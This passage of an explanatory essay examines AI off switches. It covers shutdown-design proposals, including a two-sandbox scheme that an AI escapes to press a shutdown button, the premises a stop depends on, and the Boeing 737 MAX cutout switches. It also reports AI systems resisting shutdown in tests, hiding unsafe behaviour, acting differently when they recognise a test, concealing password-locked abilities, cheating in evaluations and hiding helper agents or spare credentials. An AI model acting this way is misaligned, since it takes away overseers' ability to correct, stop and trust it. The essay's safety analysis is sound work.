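Thorstad's main objection is that an agent can meet this definition of usefulness perfectly and still collect less than it could have. Suppose an agent can collect one coin in a short game and ten in a long one. An ordinary agent extends the game and collects ten, while a neutral agent extends it half the time and averages 5.5. Both have a perfect usefulness score. If the long game offered 100 coins, the ordinary agent would collect 100 and the neutral agent would average 50.5. Thorstad shows that this gap can grow without limit.

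How much this matters depends on the job. A company that sets its invoice agent's working hours loses little if the agent doesn't try to extend them. But if an agent on a six-month project has to renew the rental of its own server, leaving the renewal to chance would be a serious defect.

### Ranking the shutdown order above the task

Benavoli and colleagues propose that a system should rank obedience to the shutdown instruction above everything else. Adding a large finite bonus for obedience isn't enough. If obeying is worth 1,000 points and each completed task is worth 10, a system would disobey if that let it complete 101 more tasks. With an infinite bonus, the system couldn't rank good work above bad, because infinity plus 10 is no greater than infinity plus 5.

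One proposed answer is a lexicographic ranking, in which the system compares its options first by whether they comply with the shutdown instruction and considers the value of the task only to break ties. No number of completed tasks can therefore make up for disobeying the instruction. Mathematicians call such preferences non-Archimedean.

The ranking also has to depend on what the human has asked for. If developers train a system on people's choices but leave out whether each person had ordered a shutdown, the system will learn whichever choice was more common. A system trained mostly on examples in which people wanted a shutdown might try to cause one during normal work. Benavoli and colleagues therefore suggest building the ranking into the system and using human preferences only to teach it its task.

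Their main assumption is that preferences about shutdown and preferences about the task don't depend on each other. This is often false in practice, because an immediate halt that is harmless for an invoice agent could be dangerous in a chemical plant. They reply that the surrounding equipment and staff should handle the move to a safe state, as a qualified pilot takes over when an autopilot shuts down. That is reasonable where someone qualified can take over, but the deployer still has to solve much of the original problem.

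Uncertainty may be a greater difficulty. In the model, the system directly chooses whether to comply, but a real system can often only change the probability that a shutdown succeeds. Under a strict ranking, even a tiny increase in that probability would outweigh any amount of useful work, so an agent might spend the whole day testing its connection to the off switch. Benavoli and colleagues recognise a similar problem with ranking "do not kill" first, since every car journey carries some risk of a fatal accident and the system might refuse to drive. They consider a shutdown instruction easier to handle because its meaning is clearer. How to build such a ranking into a working system remains an open question.

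### Making shutdown the goal

Conitzer explores designing an AI system whose primary goal is to be shut down and whose second choice is useful work. The developers would make shutdown difficult enough that a system with only safe abilities would fail to achieve it and do useful work instead. The idea draws on earlier work by Jarryd Martin and colleagues and by Simon Goldstein and Pamela Robinson.

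The system would run inside two nested sandboxes. The outer one would be as strong as possible, and the inner one would be deliberately weaker, with a shutdown button just outside it. Any dangerous ability should also make the button easy for the system to reach. For example, developers could set up a public website that shuts the system down as soon as anyone visits it. A system that gained unrestricted internet access could visit the site, and one that had become good at manipulating people could persuade someone to visit it.

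Conitzer sketches a proof that this would prevent developers from ever creating a dangerous system. It requires four assumptions:

1. For every dangerous set of abilities, some lesser set is enough to escape the inner sandbox.
2. Developers will test a system whose abilities fall between the two before they try anything more powerful.
3. That system will immediately escape and press the button.
4. The developers will then stop creating stronger systems.

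If all four assumptions hold, a dangerous system can never appear, because an earlier one would already have shut itself down and prompted its developers to stop. Conitzer regards the assumptions as strong and discusses how each could fail. Developers may overlook a dangerous ability and so provide no way to reach the button by using it. Abilities may also jump from safe to dangerous between one test and the next.

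The system might also pursue its goal in unintended ways. It could postpone the shutdown to finish other work, or shut itself down destructively. Even a successful shutdown could cause harm if people had grown dependent on the system over years. Conitzer therefore recommends the method only in addition to other safeguards.

The assumption about developers may be the hardest to satisfy. A company whose expensive new system keeps switching itself off will be tempted to strengthen the inner sandbox until the system stays on. Each time the company does this, the ability needed to reach the button gets closer to the ability needed to do serious harm.

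## What an off switch shows about safety

Developers can't yet guarantee that a capable system will accept being stopped, so people often reassure themselves that a system must be safe because someone can switch it off. The idea appeals to legislators too. Besides the AI Kill Switch Act, IT Brew mentions a US Senate bill, announced in September 2026, that proposes an "emergency button" for AI systems. The invoice company could likewise argue that its agent is safe because the bank will refuse the agent's credential on request. This argument seems to make understanding the agent unnecessary.

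It depends on six premises, which people rarely state:

1. People can recognise unsafe behaviour.
2. Someone sees it before the harm becomes irreversible.
3. Someone entitled to stop the system does so.
4. The stop reaches every running part of the system.
5. The system doesn't work against the stop.
6. The halted state is safe.

All six have to hold in the same incident. In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) apply a similar test to arguments that AI could destroy civilisation. They break each argument into steps and ask for separate evidence for each one, because evidence for one step may not support the rest. Claims of safety should be tested the same way. An engineer who presses a robot's stop button and sees it freeze has shown that the button can stop that robot, but not that anyone would have known when to press it.

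### Objections and replies

Unsafe behaviour can look like ordinary work. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that misuse may begin with a system working exactly as intended, and that people could lose authority by gradually becoming dependent, without any single decisive incident. Perez, drawing on the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith, notes that a capable system might also hide unsafe behaviour by attempting only what it expects nobody to detect, so a fall in reported incidents wouldn't show that it had become safer.

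People can notice a system's effects without understanding the system. A firm that hasn't been paid, for example, will complain. Jim Sherlock of ProCircular, quoted by IT Brew, suggests sending agents' requests through a gateway that monitors for sudden spikes in activity, unusually large data transfers and repeated permission denials. Watching for effects works well when the harm shows up in somebody else's records, as a misdirected payment does, but poorly when the harm is slow and nobody is measuring it.

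Even visible harm may be over before anyone can respond, as with the deletion at PocketOS, which took nine seconds. Perez finds the law weakest against small harms that someone must interrupt before they add up, and against catastrophes that happen too fast for a court or agency to gather evidence. A designer can respond by delaying actions that are hard to reverse. For example, the bank could hold every payment to a new recipient for a day, giving the accounts staff time to spot a fraudster. But the delay covers only the actions that someone thought to include, and it makes new suppliers wait for their money.

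People who see a hazard may also fail to act because they hesitate or don't know who is in charge. IT Brew asks whether the vendor or the customer's chief information officer presses the button when AI comes inside business software. One solution is to stop the system automatically. Perez observes that the safest design is sometimes a machine that stops itself and then summons a person, and that certified flight-control systems already override pilots in some situations. Automatic stopping avoids human hesitation, but the system has to recognise unsafe behaviour by itself, which makes the premise that such behaviour will be recognised harder to satisfy.

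Shutting down an AI system may not stop all its activity if copies, helper agents or forgotten credentials exist. Brian Trzupek of DigiCert, quoted by IT Brew, advises companies to list all their agents and divide them into small groups whose access they can revoke. This should work as long as every agent uses only the access its owner issued, but it doesn't cover an agent that finds another credential in an unrelated file.

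Some models have interfered with their own shutdown in contrived tests. Perez cites a benchmark of realistic, harmless situations in which resisting shutdown was among the least common forms of misbehaviour, but still occurred at a rate of about 16%. Defenders can reply that the bank doesn't need the agent's consent to refuse its credential. That reply is strong for today's invoice agent but weaker for a system capable enough to bypass the bank.

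Finally, halting a system can create a hazard, as when a driverless car stops in the path of an ambulance. Designers can plan a safe state and keep a fallback ready, but the fallback may deteriorate while the agent runs well. A company whose agent hasn't failed for three years has little obvious reason to keep employing clerks who can pay 960 invoices a day by hand. Halting the agent may therefore become unsafe over time, even if nobody changes the agent.

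### How the premises combine

Suppose that each premise holds with probability 0.95, given that the ones before it hold. The probability that all six hold is

0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 = 0.95⁶ ≈ 0.74

So the stop fails in about 26% of incidents, even though each premise looks reliable by itself. Nobody has measured these probabilities for a real agent, and 0.95 is only an illustration, but the calculation shows that the argument needs every premise to be very reliable.

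| Probability that each premise holds | Probability that all six hold |
|---|---|
| 90% | 53% |
| 95% | 74% |
| 99% | 94% |
| 99.9% | 99.4% |

One weak premise can greatly reduce the probability that all the premises hold. If five premises each hold with probability 0.99 and the sixth, that the halted state is safe, holds only half the time, that probability is about 48%.

Better equipment has a limited effect because the premises about recognising the behaviour, seeing it in time and acting on it concern events before anyone touches the switch. If each has a 0.95 chance of holding, all three hold 86% of the time. A company with a switch that always worked, on a system that never resisted and was always safe to halt, would still fail to stop 14% of incidents. A second switch wouldn't help in those cases, because nobody would press it.

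### How often harm begins

Now suppose that all six premises are true. The stop then limits how long each incident lasts, but it doesn't affect how many incidents there are. Over a year,

expected harm = number of incidents × average harm per incident

and the switch reduces only the average harm per incident.

An invoice agent with a perfect off switch can misdirect almost as much money as one with no switch. Suppose an agent without a switch fails on one working day in 1,000, or about once every four years, and misdirects £1,000,000 each time. That averages £250,000 a year. Another agent fails on one working day in 50, or about five times a year, but its owner always stops it after it has misdirected £41,000. That adds up to £205,000 a year, and the owner has to trace and recover payments after each failure.

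Preventing incidents requires measures other than an off switch, which doesn't limit a system's permissions. Perez notes that the Open Worldwide Application Security Project, which publishes a standard catalogue of software risks, ranks "excessive agency" among the leading risks of applications built on language models. A system has excessive agency when it is given more permission or autonomy than its task requires. The recommended remedies are to grant the narrowest permissions that will do and to require human approval before consequential actions, though neither stops a system that is already running.

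### The cutout switches of the Boeing 737 MAX

The Boeing 737 MAX had an off switch for the software that contributed to two fatal crashes. Pilots used it on two flights, one of which landed safely while the other crashed. The software followed fixed rules and was much simpler than an AI agent, so it should have been easier to stop.

*Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), a report by the US National Transportation Safety Board, explains how the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) worked on the Boeing 737 MAX. The aircraft's new engines tended to push its nose up in some conditions. To counter this, Boeing added MCAS, which pushed the nose down by moving the stabiliser, a horizontal surface at the tail. MCAS acted when either of two sensors indicated that the aircraft was meeting the air at too steep an angle.

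Pilots could reverse the movement with electric trim switches on the control wheel, but if the high reading persisted, MCAS pushed the nose down again five seconds later. They could stop this with two cutout switches that disconnected the stabiliser's electric motor. Doing so also disabled the pilots' own electric trim, so they then had to move the stabiliser by turning a wheel by hand.

An off switch can end an incident without fixing its cause. In October 2018, an angle-of-attack sensor on a Lion Air 737 MAX was reading about 20 degrees too high, which led an automated system called MCAS to push the nose down repeatedly. The crew countered several of these movements before the captain turned off the trim motor with the cutout switches. When he turned it back on, the problem returned almost immediately, so he turned it off again, and the crew used manual trim for the rest of the flight and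 landed. On the aircraft's next flight, a different crew faced the same false reading. MCAS pushed the nose down more than twenty times in six minutes, the pilots didn't fully counter the last few movements, and all 189 people on board died.

Nine days after the crash, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) issued an emergency directive that described the symptoms and told pilots to use the cutout switches and leave them in that position. According to Ethiopia's Aircraft Accident Investigation Bureau's *Aircraft Accident Investigation Preliminary Report* (2019), Ethiopian Airlines added the instructions to its flight manual within days. On 10 March 2019, the same kind of fault occurred on the airline's flight 302. In the flight recorder data, a lower stabiliser setting means a stronger push towards the ground.

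| Time (UTC) | Event | Stabiliser setting |
|---|---|---|
| 05:38:44 | The left sensor's reading goes wrong, and a stall warning begins to shake the captain's control column | About 5 to 6 |
| 05:40:00 | MCAS pushes the nose down for nine seconds | 4.6 to 2.1 |
| 05:40:12 | The captain briefly uses electric trim | 2.1 to 2.4 |
| 05:40:20 | MCAS pushes the nose down again | 2.4 to 0.4 |
| 05:40:28 | The captain uses electric trim for longer | 0.4 to 2.3 |
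| 05:40:35 | The first officer calls for the cutout switches, and the captain agrees | 2.3 |
| 05:40:41 | MCAS issues a third command, which has no effect | 2.3 |
| 05:41:54 | The first officer reports that manual trim isn't working | Between 2.3 and 2.1 |
| 05:43:11 | The pilots make two brief electric trim inputs | 2.1 to 2.3 |
| 05:43:20 | MCAS pushes the nose down a final time | 2.3 to 1.0 |

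The aircraft crashed less than half a minute later, and all 157 people on board died.

Most of the six premises held. The crew identified the right control and called for it within 35 seconds of the first automatic movement. The switches worked, since MCAS's third command didn't move the stabiliser, and MCAS couldn't bypass them. But the halted state wasn't safe, because the crew had never fully reversed that first movement and the switches froze the stabiliser in a position that still forced the nose down.

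The cutout also disabled the electric trim, the pilots' easiest way of correcting the stabiliser's position. AeroInside's *Ethiopian B38M near Bishoftu on Mar 10th 2019, impacted terrain after departure* summarises the cockpit transcript, in which both pilots strained to move the trim wheel by hand and couldn't. The electric trim inputs at 05:43:11 suggest that they then turned the motor back on, which allowed MCAS to move the stabiliser again. The crew had to choose between keeping MCAS stopped, which they couldn't sustain, and letting it act again.

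Investigators disagreed about the pilots' share in the accident. France's air accident investigation bureau, the BEA, accepts in *Accident du Boeing 737 immatriculé ET-AVJ et exploité par Ethiopian Airlines* that MCAS contributed, but criticises the Ethiopian final report of December 2022 for naming it as the only probable cause. The crew left the engines at take-off thrust, and the aircraft passed its maximum operating speed. The speed raised the forces on the control column and the trim wheel until the pilots couldn't manage them. The captain was already pulling with 80 pounds of force when the crew used the cutout switches. The first officer had only a few hundred hours of experience and seems to have been overwhelmed.

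The recorded thrust and speed support the French criticism well, but the criticism doesn't show that the off switch made the system safe. If the crew's errors mattered, the switch was safe only for pilots who would first use enough electric trim and also control their speed, while a stall warning shook the column. The earlier Lion Air crew had shown that this was possible, but Boeing and the regulator needed evidence that ordinary crews would manage it.

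They didn't have that evidence. Boeing had tested pilots in a simulator by moving the stabiliser as MCAS would, but it hadn't simulated the faulty sensor behind the movement, so the pilots faced no stall warning and no messages that speed and altitude readings disagreed. Boeing assumed, in line with FAA guidance, that pilots would recognise the problem and respond immediately. The NTSB concluded that these assumptions didn't adequately account for the effect of several simultaneous warnings. It found that the pilots' responses on the three flights differed from one another and from what Boeing had assumed.

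### What a successful test proves

Boeing's tests covered an easier problem than the one the pilots later faced. Even a realistic test proves less than people tend to think. Suppose the invoice company runs twenty drills and the stop works every time. If the stop failed 14% of the time, the chance of twenty successes in a row would be 0.86²⁰, or about 5%. Twenty successful drills therefore rule out only failure rates above about 14%, at 95% confidence.

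Showing that the failure rate is below one in 1,000 takes about 3,000 faultless drills, just as it takes 3,000 faultless test days for a repaired agent. At one drill a week, that is almost 58 years, during which the company would replace the agent, the bank's software and everyone who had taken part. A drill tests the arrangement in place that day, so every later change makes its result less relevant.

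Drills also reveal when a switch has broken without anyone noticing. The bank might change its software so that the company's cancellation request no longer works, or the only administrator who can revoke the credential might leave. Suppose such a fault occurs once every ten years on average, and the company tests the switch once a year. The fault is equally likely to occur at any point between two tests, so it lasts six months on average before a test reveals it. The switch is therefore broken for six months in every ten years, which gives a 5% chance that it is broken when somebody needs it.

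In general, if faults occur at a rate of λ per year and the interval between tests is T years, the average chance of failure on demand is roughly

λ × T / 2

as long as the result is small. Testing more often improves it quickly.

| Time between tests | Chance that the switch is broken when needed |
|---|---|
| One year | About 5% |
| Three months | About 1.3% |
| One month | About 0.4% |
| One week | About 0.1% |

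This calculation assumes that each test reveals all faults and that someone repairs them at once. Suppose instead that the monthly test revokes the bank credential but does not cover helper agents and scheduled jobs, so it finds only 80% of faults. A fuller annual test finds the rest. The chance of failure becomes 0.8 × 0.4% + 0.2 × 5%, or about 1.3%, and three-quarters of it comes from the faults that the monthly test misses. Adding helper agents and scheduled jobs to the monthly test would help more than running the existing test every week.

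### Why drills may not predict emergencies

Both calculations assume that drills resemble real emergencies. If the company always tests the stop on a quiet Tuesday morning with the administrator at her desk, the results provide little evidence about a Saturday night when she is on a plane. Repeating the drill 3,000 times would only give a precise estimate of how reliably the stop works when she is at her desk on a quiet morning.

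Novel behaviour is hard to prepare for because nobody can rehearse a failure they haven't imagined. The company's staff may have practised stopping an agent that pays the wrong accounts. They would be less prepared for one that pays the right accounts but emails suppliers to renegotiate their contracts, because revoking the bank credential wouldn't stop the emails. New abilities also create new ways to fail. Sienicki and Sienicki describe a "capability-control gap" between what AI systems can do and people's capacity to monitor, restrain and interrupt them. They caution that there is no agreed measure of either, and that a growing gap may still leave enough control. A company that gives its agent new tools every few months but repeats last year's drill can't know whether it still has enough control.

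A system that recognises a shutdown test may also behave differently in it than in ordinary use, which makes the result less reliable. Perez notes that models in shutdown experiments often suspect they are being tested. In another experiment, researchers trained a model to hide an ability unless it received a secret password. Similarly, people at Volkswagen programmed diesel cars to cheat in emissions tests, so a pass was poor evidence of the cars' emissions on the road.

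Suppose one agent always accepts a stop and another accepts it only when it recognises a drill. Both would pass every drill, so the company can't tell which one it has by running more drills. A stop that acts outside the agent is less exposed to this problem, because the bank would refuse either agent's credential. But an agent could still behave differently outside a drill by hiding a helper agent or obtaining a spare credential beforehand.

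The company expects about five false alarms a year, and these provide useful evidence. Each one tests the decision to stop, the controls and the fallback under fairly realistic conditions, because neither the clerk who responds nor the agent has been told that the alarm is harmless. If staff record how long each step took and what failed, these interruptions, which would have happened anyway, also serve as unannounced drills.

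### What a good drill includes

A drill should test as many of the six premises as it safely can. The invoice company might do it like this.

1. Someone outside the accounts department chooses the date and tells only the people needed to prevent real damage.
2. That person plants a fault, such as altered bank details on a few invoices for £1, with the payments going to an account the company controls.
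3. The accounts staff work normally. If nobody notices within an agreed time, the drill counts as a failure.
4. Whoever notices has to order the stop without help from the people who built the agent.
5. An observer checks the bank, the email account and the ledger for any activity that continues after the stop.
6. The agent stays off for three days while the accounts staff pay the bills by hand.
7. The company restarts the agent only after meeting its usual conditions.

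Planting a fault in a shutdown drill matters because pressing a button at an arranged time doesn't test whether anyone would recognise the problem. Some drills should also take place when the usual manager is away. If the stop then fails, the company has learned that stopping the system depends on one person.

A three-day drill can reveal a weak fallback that a shorter one would hide. Suppose the agent normally handles 120 invoices an hour, and two clerks can each check and pay twenty. After an hour without the agent, the backlog is only eighty invoices, and everyone might conclude that the fallback works. After three eight-hour days, it is 1,920. The company would discover that it needs more clerks, a way to pay urgent bills first or an agreement with its suppliers about late payment. It might also discover that its newer clerks have never paid an invoice without the agent.

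A full drill isn't always safe, because some machines and plants are dangerous to halt abruptly. Operators of hazardous systems therefore need simulators for most of their training. These should reproduce the alarms and misleading readings that would accompany the real fault, which Boeing's simulators did not. The NTSB recommended that manufacturers consider the effect of all possible warnings on pilots. It also asked the FAA to develop sound methods for checking assumptions about how people respond. A joint study by the FAA and the industry had already reported in 2002 that there was no method for estimating how likely people were to make errors with a particular design.

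### Independent checks

A system's builders are poorly placed to judge its off switch on their own. They know which control to use, they tend to test the failures they designed for, and they may lose money if the test goes badly. An independent examiner should therefore choose some of the test scenarios. An outsider who only watched Boeing's simulator sessions could have confirmed that pilots responded well without noticing that the simulation left out the warnings.

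Examiners also need evidence that doesn't come from the system itself. According to Perez, the UK's AI Security Institute reported in July 2026 that every leading model it tested had tried to cheat in evaluations, and that none reliably admitted it. For the invoice agent, the bank's records would provide this evidence. For a model developer, an examiner might need the original logs, the permissions and the freedom to interview staff.

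Developers currently tell outsiders very little. Perez reports that the developers of 25 of the 30 agents in the 2025 index disclosed no results from internal safety tests. Perez also compared leading developers' safety frameworks and found none that committed to designing systems that can be interrupted or provided for halting a model already running. An examiner would have no published standard from the developer for judging its stop mechanism.

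In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, and OpenAI committed to the same arrangement. Perez objects that the wider proposal concerns the pace of development and doesn't settle how to stop a system already in use. This is a fair objection, but evaluators with that much access could also examine how systems are stopped, if the companies asked them to. Perez would go further and give public authorities and independent evaluators an enforceable right to the evidence a stop depends on. A right would be more dependable than a promise, because a company under suspicion has the strongest reason to limit access.

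A small company can't afford a resident evaluator for its invoice agent. It could ask its internal auditor or another department to plan the shutdown drill, and ask the bank to confirm when the payments stopped. This is less independent, but the planner would at least have different habits from the people who run the agent.

### The value of a stop that works most of the time

An off switch is worth having despite these difficulties. Ray Wang of Constellation Research told IT Brew that "you should be able to turn something off", though he admitted that it isn't easy. An agent that can spend money should at minimum have an off switch, because testing won't remove every fault.

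Even a stop that sometimes fails can prevent large losses. Suppose again that the invoice agent misdirects payments on one day in 1,000, or once every four years on average. A successful stop limits the loss from an incident to £41,000, compared with £1,000,000 if the stop fails.

| Reliability of the stop | Average amount misdirected in a year |
|---|---|
| No stop | £250,000 |
| 74% | About £74,000 |
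| 99% | About £13,000 |
| 100% | About £10,000 |

A stop that fails in a quarter of incidents still prevents 70% of the loss. Cutout switches also helped the first Lion Air crew, though they didn't save the Ethiopian flight.

A stop is most valuable for ordinary faults that develop over minutes or hours, such as a misread tax code or a run of duplicate payments. It also lets a company give an agent limited permissions at first and learn from mistakes. Without a stop, the company would have to be almost certain of the agent before using it.

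### How a switch can make people less safe

The benefit of an off switch disappears if the switch encourages people to take greater risks. For example, a manager might refuse to let the invoice agent pay new suppliers, change bank details or approve its own exceptions, then allow all three after a successful demonstration of the switch, giving the agent more opportunities to go wrong.

If a working stop prevented all harm and a failed one prevented none, a stop that worked 74% of the time would leave 26% of the original harm. Incidents would have to become nearly four times as frequent (1 / 0.26) to cancel out the benefit. For the invoice agent, a smaller increase would be enough, because even a successful stop leaves £41,000 misdirected. If incidents became about 3.4 times as frequent, the company would lose as much as it would have with no stop and the old permissions. New permissions may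 also make each incident more expensive. If the damage per incident doubled, incidents would need to become only 1.7 times as frequent.

This effect is hard to notice because incidents were already rare. An agent that used to go wrong once in four years and now goes wrong once a year may still run for many months without trouble. Meanwhile the company sees the time saved every day, and each month without an incident looks like further evidence that the new permissions were safe.

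The Boeing 737 MAX shows how expecting a human to respond can lower the standard for a machine. In certification, a manufacturer rates the severity of each possible failure, and a more severe rating brings stricter requirements for equipment, procedures and training. Boeing rated an unwanted activation of MCAS in normal flight as "major", which ranks below "hazardous" and "catastrophic". The NTSB found that this rating assumed the pilots would respond in time. MCAS therefore had to meet less demanding requirements than a system whose failure Boeing considered catastrophic.

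Perez cites a study by Ben Green of forty-one policies that require people to oversee government algorithms. Green concluded that the policies make the algorithms seem legitimate by promising human oversight that people can't provide. A stop button might similarly make an agent seem acceptable when nobody should have deployed it.

A company can guard against this by deciding the agent's permissions as if the stop might fail. Before letting the agent pay new suppliers, the company should ask how much money the agent could lose in two days if nobody intervened, and whether the company could bear that loss. If it couldn't, it should set a spending limit at the bank or withhold the permission. The stop is then extra protection rather than the reason for taking the risk.

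### What else a claim of safety needs

To claim that an agent is safe, a company needs evidence about how often it goes wrong, how much damage it can do and whether people can manage without it.

| Question | Evidence that would help | For the invoice agent |
|---|---|---|
| How often does it behave unsafely? | Faults counted over a known amount of real work | Wrong payments per 100,000, checked against orders and bank records |
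| How much harm can it do before a stop? | Limits that someone has tried to exceed | The most it can send to new accounts in one day |
| Will people notice? | The share of planted faults that they find | Altered invoices that clerks catch, and how quickly |
| Does it act the same way when no test is apparent? | A comparison of test results with records of ordinary work | Payments on drill days compared with other days |
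| Can the work continue without it? | A fallback exercise lasting several days | Bills paid on time with the agent off |

Some of this evidence is easier to gather than evidence about the stop. If an auditor checks 30,000 payments and finds no errors, the true error rate is probably below one in 10,000, by the same statistical rule that applies to drills. The agent makes that many payments in about 31 working days. Checking them would take about 1,500 hours at three minutes each, so the company might reasonably accept a smaller sample and a less precise answer.

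A system with a low error rate can still pose a serious risk. At 240,000 payments a year, one error in 10,000 means 24 wrong payments, which the company could probably handle. But many errors can also happen at once, for example if an update sends every payment to the wrong account for a day. After 31 days without such an event, the company can conclude only that it happens on fewer than about one day in ten. To limit that danger, the company has to rely on spending limits, careful testing of updates and the stop.

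How far a developer can rely on an off switch depends on the kind of harm the system could cause. A company can learn a lot about a payment agent by catching and correcting its small mistakes. If a system could cause deaths or destroy irreplaceable data within seconds, nobody would have time to press a switch, and learning its failure rate from experience would be too dangerous. Its developer would need strong evidence, before anyone used it, that such failures were extremely rare, or would have to deny it access to anything it could use to cause that harm.
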